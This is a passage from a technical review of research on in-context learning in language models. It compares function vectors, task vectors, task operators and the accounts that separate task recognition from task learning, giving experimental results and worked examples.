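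The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the extracted vector doesn't make the model choose a direction according to the query. With an ordinary prompt, the model could solve this problem by giving more weight to demonstrations that resemble the query, so that its answer for "D" draws on "B → b". A gradient step or a kernel smoother weights demonstrations in this way, but the researchers did not test whether Llama-7B does.

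The limit also doesn't apply when the answer is a single number, because a rule that multiplies the inputs by one row of weights has rank one. It is therefore compatible with Yang, Lin and colleagues' finding that one vector carried much of an unfamiliar rule in a small regression model.

As a remedy, Dong and colleagues insert a different task vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt. In Llama-13B, average accuracy on the mixed tasks was:

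| Demonstrations in the prompt | Ordinary prompt (%) | One task vector added (%) | A vector at every arrow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

The extra vectors raised accuracy by only one or two points, about as much as it varied between runs. If rank were the main obstacle, a second independent vector should have helped much more, as it does in the two-letter example.

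### The same task in another format

A vector for "antonym" would be more useful if it didn't depend on how the prompt presents the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect. They presented each relation as English word pairs, French or Spanish word pairs, and English multiple-choice questions.

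In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same format. Vectors for the same task were nearly orthogonal when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple choice, even when the multiple-choice answer was a word instead of a letter.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for attention heads that represent the task the same way across formats. They gave a head a high score if it produced similar outputs for prompts with the same task, whatever their format. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector. Across four models, the 20 highest-scoring heads and the 20 with the largest causal effect had between zero and four heads in common.

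To compare the two kinds of vector, they used prompts with three demonstrations of one task followed by two of English-to-French translation. In an antonym example with the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". Adding an antonym vector raised these tokens the most:

| Prompts used to extract the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
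|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", as in "sucré", up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| English multiple choice | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vectors carried over the language or layout of their source prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects when the source and test prompts shared a format, but their effects were more consistent when the formats differed. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English prompts led the model to give Spanish antonyms, so the vector supplied the antonym relation while the language came from the test prompt.

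Concept vectors had very little effect on prompts that contained only a query. They seem able to strengthen a task that is already present but not to start one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the concept heads might detect a task that the FV heads then carry out, or might belong to a backup mechanism.

The near-right angles between function vectors are weaker evidence of separate task representations than they seem, because differences in prompt format can also produce them. Suppose the vector for antonyms is (10, 0, 2) when extracted from word pairs and (0, 10, 2) when extracted from multiple-choice questions, where the first two entries represent the formats and the third represents "antonym". The cosine between them is 0.04, although both contain the same task component. Vectors for two different tasks in the same format would have a cosine near 1, because the format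 component dominates both.

The patching results are consistent with this. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted English word pairs, the best head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23. In the other direction, activations from English word pairs raised the probability of the correct multiple-choice answer by only 0.02. The relation alone isn't enough for multiple choice, because the model must also compare the options. Opiełka and colleagues take the near-right angles to mean that no shared task component is linearly accessible across formats, but subtracting each format's average vector before comparing tasks might reveal one.

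Nadaf found much better transfer between prompts with different wording. In Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors scored 0.738 in the template they came from and 0.744 in other templates. Across all six models, matching the original template's style (natural, symbolic, question or formal) made no significant difference. The largest drop in Llama, 0.176 for English to Spanish, came mainly from a few templates that had produced poor vectors. Vectors that worked better in their own template also tended to work better in others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Poor extraction therefore explains much of the apparent failure to transfer. But the analysis included only tasks whose vectors worked in their own template, so it can't explain tasks for which extraction never succeeded.

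The two sets of results are compatible. Rewording "The opposite of X is" leaves the expected answer the same, whereas switching to French or multiple choice changes it. Nadaf also subtracted the activations produced by prompts without demonstrations, which probably removed much of the format component. Todd and colleagues got function vectors to work in ordinary sentences, which shows that a function vector can work with new wording, but not that it is independent of format.

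### Instructions instead of demonstrations

A prompt can also state the task, as in "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from such instructions. They replaced the shuffled demonstrations in Todd and colleagues' procedure with uninformative text, such as an instruction for a different task or a passage from Wikipedia. Adding these vectors to prompts containing only a query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

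The models mostly used different attention heads for instructions and demonstrations. Of the top 20 heads for each, seven were shared in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so this small overlap is probably not due to chance. Heads chosen with instructions generally worked better for building demonstration vectors than heads chosen with demonstrations did for building instruction vectors.

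Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy more than adding either one, which suggests that they hold different information. But Davidson and colleagues found that in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from making the added vector larger.

Other work emphasizes what the two kinds of prompt share. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* reports that instructions and examples engage some of the same mechanisms despite large differences in performance. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* reports that instructions alone can produce task vectors in models that process images and text. Both findings are consistent with a partial overlap.

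These results also show that a model can form a usable task vector without implicit gradient descent on demonstrations. An instruction has no input-output pairs, so it gives the model no errors to reduce. Demonstrations may still produce their vectors in a different way, because the overlap in heads is small.

A model may also be able to use a vector that it doesn't form well itself. Instruction vectors worked much better in post-trained models, yet Davidson and colleagues could steer the base versions with vectors taken from those models. So when extracting a vector from a base model fails, its later layers may still be able to do the task.

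### Corrections that depend on the query

Two recent methods replace the fixed vector with a change that depends on the query. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start by splitting a head's attention between the demonstrations and all other tokens. Let w be the share of attention on the other tokens, and let u′ be the head's output if it attended only to those. If the demonstration tokens have attention shares αᵢ and values vᵢ, the head's actual output is

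u = wu′ + b, where b = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

If 60% of the attention falls on the demonstrations, w is 0.4. The head's output is then 0.4 times what it would have taken from the rest of the prompt, plus b from the demonstrations.

This identity holds for any prompt and any weights, as does Dherin and colleagues' implicit weight update. Experiments have to show whether one can average w and b over some queries and reuse the averages on others. Xiong and colleagues do this for every head, at several kinds of token position, and call the result a task operator. Unlike a function vector, the operator also scales the head's current output, which depends on the query.

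They compared the methods using eight demonstrations. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy in per cent was:

| Task | Query alone | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.6 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| Changing to upper case | 0.0 | 88.3 | 50.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversing a sequence | 0.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 51.6 | 48.4 |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 28.1 | 37.5 |
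| GSM8K maths problems | 37.9 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 75.8 | 80.1 |

Function vectors failed on these tasks in only some models. In Qwen3-8B, they reached 57.0% on removing duplicates, compared with 65.6% for the task operator and 76.6% for an ordinary prompt. A poor result in one model therefore doesn't show that the task is beyond any function vector.

Much of the operator's advantage comes from acting at more positions. In Qwen3-4B, translation and upper case worked just as well when the operator acted only on the fixed words of the prompt template. But accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 39.1% to 8.6% when the operator skipped the query's content tokens, and accuracy at removing duplicates fell from 17.2% to 2.3% when it skipped the answer tokens. A vector added at the last token before the answer doesn't act on the query's content tokens or the answer tokens.

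The scaling may matter less than Xiong and colleagues claim. When they used only w or only b at the template positions, translation accuracy fell to zero. But an ordinary task vector, which involves no scaling, reached 43.8% on the same task in the same model. The failure of b alone therefore doesn't show that every fixed vector would fail without scaling.

The task operator also holds far more information than a single task vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, b contains 131,072 numbers for each token position, 32 times as many. The operator's success shows that much of the demonstrations' effect carries over to new queries, but it doesn't show that the effect fits into one vector.

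Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that accuracy is too coarse a test of a task vector. They instead measure how closely its predicted probabilities match those of the ordinary prompt, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over queries:

d = E[Σ꜀ P_prompt(c) log(P_prompt(c) / P_vector(c))]

where c runs over the possible labels. Suppose the prompt gives "positive" a probability of 90% and the vector gives it 60%. Both produce the same answer, but d is about 0.23 instead of zero.

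For four existing extraction methods, Kwon and colleagues found that lower d correlated with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations had a magnitude above 0.6. This is partly expected, because the ordinary prompt was the more accurate method on these tasks. d is more useful for testing whether a vector reproduces ICL, since two methods can be equally accurate and still make different predictions.

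Kwon and colleagues then designed a method to lower d. They ran 256 unlabelled queries with and without the demonstrations. From the last layer's hidden state without demonstrations, h, they fitted a matrix W to predict how the demonstrations change that state. For a new query, they add Wh to h. They call Wh a linear task vector, although it changes with every query because only W is fixed.

Average accuracy on eight classification tasks was:

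| Method | Llama 2 13B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Function vector | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Task vector | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| Linear task vector | 79.5 | 75.5 |
| Ordinary prompt | 83.0 | 82.7 |

The largest improvement came on Subj, the task of telling subjective from objective sentences. In Llama 2 13B, the fixed vectors scored about 50%, which is chance, while the linear task vector scored 78.8% and the ordinary prompt 82.3%. On numerical regression in Llama 3.1 8B, the linear task vector barely improved on function vectors. Its squared error was 5.13, compared with 5.23 for function vectors and 3.97 for the ordinary prompt.

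At the last layer, a fixed vector would raise a given label's score by the same amount for every query. The matrix can raise the score of "subjective" for one sentence and "objective" for another, and it is not limited to rank one. But because it acts after all the layers, it reproduces the result of ICL without using the model's own mechanisms for carrying out a task. Its success is therefore little evidence about what later layers do with a task vector during ordinary prompting.

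### Tasks for which no vector turned up

Whether an extraction succeeds can depend on the token position. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* found that effective function vectors and task vectors tended to appear only at the colon just before an answer. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that replacing activations at one position never transferred the task, even though a probe could identify the task there with 100% accuracy. Replacing activations at several positions, at about 30% of the model's depth, transferred it 96% of the time. So a probe can identify a task from an activation that isn't enough to make the model perform it.

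*Single-Position Intervention Fails* suggests that earlier function vectors worked because averaging over many prompts captured this distributed information. Averaging can't explain Hendel and colleagues' results, because each of their task vectors came from one position in one prompt. Differences between the tasks may matter more. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) also concludes that several specific vectors are involved rather than one.

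Training a vector directly is a better test of whether one could work. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* reports that trained vectors are more accurate than extracted ones and work at arbitrary layers and positions. As in the visual-relation experiments, extraction can evidently miss vectors the model can use, whether or not demonstrations produce them.

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* describes a failure whose cause is still unresolved. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation cue is "not", and its scope is the part of the sentence it affects. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested whether vectors could make GPT-J and Qwen3-4B identify the cue, or give the scope by copying it out, marking it with brackets or naming its last word.

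Like Todd and colleagues, they counted only sentences that the model handled correctly with ten demonstrations. The vectors reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B on finding the cue, but between 0% and 50% on scope, where task vectors often did better than function vectors.

Finding negation cues may not require much understanding of negation. On the full test set with ten demonstrations, the models found the cue in 62.0% and 64.3% of sentences, while a simple baseline scored 64.7%, so the vectors could be triggering a shallow rule.

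Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the scope task may be hard to recognise when answers are several words long, or that the models may lack the concept of scope. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the answer was only the last word. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the results for Qwen3-4B. With ten demonstrations, it gave the full scope correctly in 76.0% of sentences, compared with 55.7% for a simple baseline.

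Training a vector directly on the scope task would help settle this. If the vector worked on new sentences, the problem would be in the extraction or in what the demonstrations lead the model to write. If it failed at every layer and position while ten demonstrations still succeeded, the model would probably need more information from the prompt than one vector can carry. Running the same test on a task that swaps the case of letters would show whether the rank-one limit of linear attention also applies to a language model.

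## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

Function vectors work best on tasks like antonyms and capital cities, which are common in the text that language models learn from. The best evidence for gradient-like computation comes from regression problems with newly drawn weights, which a model can't recall from training. Function vectors may therefore explain how a model retrieves a task it already knows, while something like optimisation explains how it fits a rule it doesn't know. Testing this means separating task recognition from task learning in a model's behaviour, then checking whether different parts of the model carry them out.

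### Random and flipped labels

The distinction comes from behavioural experiments on models that are now several generations old. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the labels of the demonstrations in classification prompts with random ones and found that accuracy often fell only slightly. If the models had been learning how to label the texts from the demonstrations, random labels should have reduced them to guessing. The demonstrations apparently served mainly to show the task, its labels and the answer format.

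In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues gave models examples with flipped labels. When negative reviews were labelled "positive", larger models tended to adopt the reversed rule, while smaller ones kept to the ordinary meaning of the words. Recognising a known task can't by itself produce the reversed answers, unless classifying sentiment with swapped labels is also a known task.

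In the same year, Pan and colleagues separated the two abilities by changing the labels in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. A model given random labels can rely only on recognition, while one given arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1 must learn the mapping from the demonstrations. Larger models and extra demonstrations helped learning much more than recognition. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) still uses this distinction.

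None of these results rules out gradient descent. An inner model that starts from zero would learn nothing useful from random labels, because their effects cancel on average. If it instead starts from weights that already classify reviews well, a few steps on random labels would make it less confident without changing most of its answers, and enough steps on flipped labels would reverse them. Changing the labels is therefore a better test of whether a model is recognising a task or learning one than of whether it uses function vectors or gradient descent.

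### Regression from numbers in the prompt

Numerical rules with random coefficients are a cleaner case of task learning. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 language models prompts with 50 examples written out as text and asked for the output of one more input. In one of the tasks, only one of three input numbers affected the output. The mean absolute errors over 100 datasets included:

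| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

The last two are standard methods that combine many decision trees. The coefficients ranged up to 100 and the prompts gave inputs to two decimal places, so rounding alone would cause an error of about 0.12. Claude 3 Opus therefore came close to the best possible result without any training on this format.

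The language models also did well on several curved functions, including some that Vacareanu and colleagues invented so that the models were less likely to have seen them before. The models did poorly when neural networks with random weights generated the outputs. This may be because the models recognise a familiar type of function and then fit its coefficients, which would combine recognition and learning in a single task. The random networks' outputs may also be harder to predict.

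These results show that a model pretrained on text can fit a new rule, but they don't show how it does so. The models' explanations sometimes disagreed with their predictions, so the explanations are not reliable evidence of the method. The work on regression-trained transformers found that several algorithms converge to the same answer, so predictions alone can't identify the algorithm, and Vacareanu and colleagues did not look inside the models.

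### Separate heads for labels and answers

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities in different attention heads. They define recognition as identifying the set of possible labels, and learning as mapping the query to the right one. The output matrix of a language model has a vector w for every token, and the dot product of w with the final residual stream gives that token's score. If a is a head's output at the last position, y* the right label and y′ a wrong one, the two measures are:

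recognition score = length of the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors

learning score = average over y′ of a·(w_y* − w_y′), divided by the recognition score

Suppose the vectors for "positive" and "negative" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the right answer is "positive". A head with output (3, 3, 1) has a recognition score of about 4.2, but its learning score is 0 because it raises both labels equally. A head with output (1, −1, 4) has a recognition score of about 1.4, and its learning score is also about 1.4, the highest possible here. The division in the learning score removes the effect of size, which might otherwise put the same heads in both groups. The small overlap between the groups is therefore partly a result of how the learning score is defined.

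The experiments covered seven classification datasets and six models with 3 to 34 billion weights, with eight demonstrations per prompt. In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of heads by recognition score cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% by learning score reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%, because the model still usually gave a valid label but chose the wrong one more often.

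Yang and colleagues then scrambled the letters of the demonstrated texts, which left no mapping to learn. Removing the learning heads now barely affected performance, while removing the recognition heads still greatly reduced it. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1, the pattern reversed.

They also added the heads' summed outputs to prompts without demonstrations. The recognition heads' vector raised classification accuracy to about the few-shot level, and the learning heads' vector helped less. On a task that asked for a positive or negative film review, the learning heads' vector worked better, so a vector can do more than identify a set of labels.

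These results show that a model uses partly different heads to identify the possible labels and to choose among them. They are weaker evidence about the difference between recognising a known task and learning a new one. A model doesn't need demonstrations to learn that "I like this movie" is positive, and the learning heads attend mainly to the query, so they may be applying an ability from pretraining. The test with arbitrary labels comes closer to testing whether a model can learn a new rule, but only the category names are new.

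In that test, the model still had to recognise 0 and 1 as the possible labels, but removing the recognition heads had little effect on its ability to do so. This is a problem for Yang and colleagues' description of these heads as a foundation shared across tasks, which they base on the top recognition heads overlapping more between datasets than the top learning heads do. The recognition heads may be tied to the original label words. The experiments don't test whether the learning heads take gradient steps.

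### How many tasks a model trains on

In small models, researchers can control exactly which tasks are new. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues, in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, trained transformers on a fixed set of regression rules and varied the size of the set. They compared the transformers with two predictors. One assumes that the prompt must come from a training rule. If those rules have weight vectors wₖ and the noise has variance σ², it predicts with

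w = Σₖ pₖwₖ, where pₖ is proportional to exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − wₖ·xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

The other is ridge regression, which allows for any weights. Suppose the training rules are y = x and y = 3x, the noise variance is 1 and the ridge penalty is 1. The two predictors then estimate these slopes:

| Demonstrations | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Known rule y = 3x: (1, 3), (2, 6) | 3.00 | 2.50 |
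| New rule y = 2.5x: (1, 2.5), (2, 5) | 2.99 | 2.08 |
| The same new rule, ten copies of each demonstration | 3.00 | 2.45 |

The memorising predictor needs less data when the rule is known, but extra demonstrations of a new rule only make it assign more probability to the wrong slope.

Raventós and colleagues found a threshold in the number of training rules. Below it, their transformers behaved like the memorising predictor, and above it they came close to ridge regression, even on new rules. The second result is surprising because memorising gives a lower error on the training rules. Similarly, the layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained aligned with gradient descent only when training included enough different problems.

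Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A memorising predictor has to store every training task, while a generalising one needs only a general formula. After N training steps on D tasks, their model gives the memorising predictor the log odds

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. The last term measures how much more complex that predictor is, based on how small standard software can compress each predictor's code and data. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained transformers. The transformer's prediction is an average of the two predictors' predictions, weighted by these odds.

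For example, let γ be 1, α be ½, the loss difference 0.1 and the complexity term 10. After 2,500 steps, η is 5 − 10 = −5, and the memorising predictor has a weight of 0.7%. Its weight is 50% after 10,000 steps and 99.3% after 22,500. Doubling the complexity term delays the halfway point to 40,000 steps. This shift towards the memorising predictor would explain why a transformer can handle new tasks for part of its training and later lose the ability.

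The formula predicted transformers' outputs on three kinds of problem with only three fitted constants, reaching an R² of 0.97 on regression. Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that, with enough training tasks, longer training only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. They saw a slow drift towards memorising even at high task diversity. The threshold may therefore partly reflect how long researchers train, although the drift might never finish if the two predictors give almost the same answers.

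### Two circuits in one small architecture

Both predictors describe outputs, so they do not show whether a transformer recalls a task with a vector or fits a rule with gradient steps. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits in two-layer models. Their sequences came from ten-symbol Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. They trained the models on a fixed set of these chains.

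In models that memorised the chains, the first layer turned every pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector λ. The second attention layer averaged these vectors, and the last MLP used the average and the current symbol to predict the next:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector. When they inserted the φ from one chain into a sequence from another, the model predicted according to the chain that φ came from. This is a small-scale version of the function-vector account. Each piece of the context adds a term to an average, much as single demonstrations add up to a function vector in Gemma 2 2B.

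In models that generalised, the second layer instead contained an induction head, which averaged what had followed earlier copies of the current symbol, a method that works for any chain. This circuit learns a new rule by counting, without repeated optimisation, although a single gradient step from zero can produce the same counts.

The induction head formed when training included more than about 94 chains. Between that threshold and an estimated 7,000 chains, models first generalised and later memorised. The lower threshold depended on which circuit formed first. Slowing the growth of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and helping the memorising circuit by supplying the chain's identity raised the threshold tenfold. So the mechanism a model uses depends on its training history as well as on the task.

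### Attempts at a single theory

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, put both abilities in one model. They trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, on Markov chains and on linear regression. They define a task vector θₖ as the average hidden state for task k after a long context, minus the average over all tasks. For known tasks, the hidden state was approximately

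h = overall average + Σₖ βₖθₖ + a vector for the current token

The weights βₖ closely followed the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks given the context. When Yan and colleagues set the weights to other values, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks.

New tasks don't fit into this space. Three task vectors span only a plane, while a six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary freely. In models trained on three common tasks and many rare ones, the hidden states for new tasks became almost orthogonal to the plane of the three common tasks. Yan and colleagues then subtracted the part of the hidden state that lay in the plane, or the part along a few directions outside it that they had chosen for their importance to rare tasks. The loss of in-context improvement, in per cent, was:

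| Data | In the plane: common tasks | In the plane: new tasks | Outside the plane: common tasks | Outside the plane: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Markov chains | 132 | 13 | 2 | 100 |
| Regression | 84 | −1 | 3 | 85 |

A value of 100 means that the context no longer helps. These results are the best causal evidence for the proposed division, because each intervention impairs one ability and leaves the other largely intact.

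These models could recall known tasks before they could learn new ones, the reverse of the order that Wurgaft and colleagues describe. This is probably because three common tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences and are easy to memorise.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In 12 pretrained models, Yan and colleagues compared familiar word tasks with versions that applied an unnatural change to the input or the answer. As demonstrations accumulated, prompts for the familiar tasks moved towards the right task vector, while those for the altered tasks stayed almost orthogonal to the task vectors in nearly all the models. But a familiar task left out of the set might also lie mostly outside the space of the others. Yan and colleagues did not intervene on these models and acknowledge that causal tests on them have yet to be done.

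Tang, Jiang and colleagues propose in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) that related tasks differ in only a few respects. They write a rule's weights as w = Uβ, where U contains a small number of directions shared by all the tasks and β is the position of one task among them. If inputs have 1,000 entries but the rules differ along only two directions, the demonstrations need to determine only two numbers. They prove that ridge regression then splits into a regression on those few coordinates and an error term from the irrelevant directions. On this view, a model could learn U during pretraining and still have to fit β from the prompt, so each prompt would involve both recognition and learning.

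They tested the idea in Llama 3 8B with 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. They copied part of the residual stream at layer 30 from a prompt with consistent demonstrations into one with corrupted demonstrations and the same query:

| What they copied | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0 |
| 73 directions associated with the targets | 60.5 |
| The other 4,023 directions | 40.0 |
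| The whole state | 65.5 |

The intact prompt scored 66.0%. However, Llama 3 8B has only 32 layers, so the model may already have computed the answer by layer 30. The 73 directions could therefore encode the answer, "Paris", instead of the task, "capital city". Function vectors, by contrast, lose most of their effect on such tasks when researchers add them in late layers. Copying the directions from a prompt with a different query would show whether they encode the task or the answer.

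*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* offers a mechanism that joins function vectors and regression more directly. Each layer collects one small statistic from the demonstrations and adds it to a running record Φ, which is the function vector so far:

φₗ₊₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ λₗ₊₁(xᵢ, yᵢ, Φₗ)

The MLP uses the record to select the next quantity to measure, and attention averages that quantity over the demonstrations. In linear regression, this average is (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢWxᵢ for some matrix W. A gradient step from zero computes the same sum, apart from W and a scale factor, so here the function vector consists of selected parts of a gradient.

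Choosing measurements one at a time helps only if early results change what is worth measuring. The theory therefore predicts a benefit when the rules form a tree, where the sign of one weight determines which weight matters next, but not when the rules' weights follow a normal distribution. Trained models behaved as predicted. With 256 rules in a tree, a model that collected one number in each of eight layers beat a one-layer model that collected eight numbers at once. Inserting the measurement choices from a distant branch into early layers raised the error, as expected if later layers depend on the record of earlier measurements.

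This is good evidence that a function vector can be a working state instead of a finished label. But the models were trained on all 256 rules, so the experiment is about finding a known rule efficiently and doesn't test whether they can learn a new one. The main models also had an unusual design that kept the record separate from the inputs, although deeper models still had an advantage when the design was more conventional.

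### What the accounts predict

| Test | A vector selects a known task | Gradient steps fit an inner model | Results that discriminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Little harm if the inputs and label names reveal the task | Chance from a zero start, little harm from a good start | None so far, because nobody knows where the inner model would start |
| Flipped or arbitrary labels | Failure, unless the altered task is also known | Gradual adoption of the new labels | Success in larger models counts against recall alone |
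| New rules | The nearest known task, or a blend of known tasks | An approach to the new rule, as far as the model's features allow | Regression by language models favours learning, by an unknown algorithm |
| More examples | Gains end once the task is clear | Gains continue until the rule is clear | Gains on new rules favour learning, and only their pattern across layers can identify the algorithm |
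| Vector injection | A vector averaged over prompts works on new queries | An average works only if the prompts share a rule | Success on word tasks fits recall, but a vector from one prompt could hold a fitted rule |
| Head removal | A few heads matter greatly | Damage depends on how many steps the removed heads carry out | The different effects of removing Yang and colleagues' recognition heads and learning heads favour two components, but don't show what either computes |

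Most of these tests distinguish recall from learning, but few distinguish gradient descent from other ways to learn. Order sensitivity is evidence mainly against full-batch gradient descent. Single task vectors fail on two-way mappings, but this doesn't show that the model uses gradient steps to handle them.

### The case against a clean division

The proposal pairs two contrasts, known versus new tasks and vectors versus gradient descent, that don't have to go together. Whether a task is known or new depends on what the model learned in training. A vector is where the model stores information, while gradient descent is a way to compute it. In Yan and colleagues' models, the directions outside the task plane hold statistics of the current context, such as the ridge solution for a new regression rule, so these models store a new rule in a vector too. Similarly, in the small regression models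 of Yang, Lin and colleagues, a single activation carried much of an unfamiliar rule.

The same circuit may both recognise known tasks and learn new ones. In a simplified version of their memorising circuit, Gibson and colleagues found that the same sequence of encoding, averaging and decoding could generalise to new chains with suitable dimensions. Finding a task vector in a language model is therefore not enough to conclude that the model is recalling a task.

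Many tasks are partly known to the model. The transformer that Han and colleagues trained on grouped regression problems recognised which four inputs mattered and then fitted new weights to them. Sentiment classification with flipped labels combines a familiar distinction with unfamiliar names, and addition with every answer one too high combines two familiar operations. *Beyond Prediction* allows for partial recognition by asking which components of a task's concept a model recovers from the demonstrations.

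A model can mix its strategies even where the tasks are clearly separate. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, a transformer near the crossover gives both predictors substantial weight on the same prompt.

A direct test of whether a language model uses separate components for recall and learning would compare a familiar mapping with an invented one that uses the same words and format. For example, one could translate English words into French, and the other could pair them with random French words. If the components are separate, removing the directions that carry the familiar mapping should leave the invented one intact, and vice versa. Showing that the learning component performs gradient descent would take a further experiment, with an invented numerical rule for which gradient descent and other candidate algorithms would produce different intermediate results.
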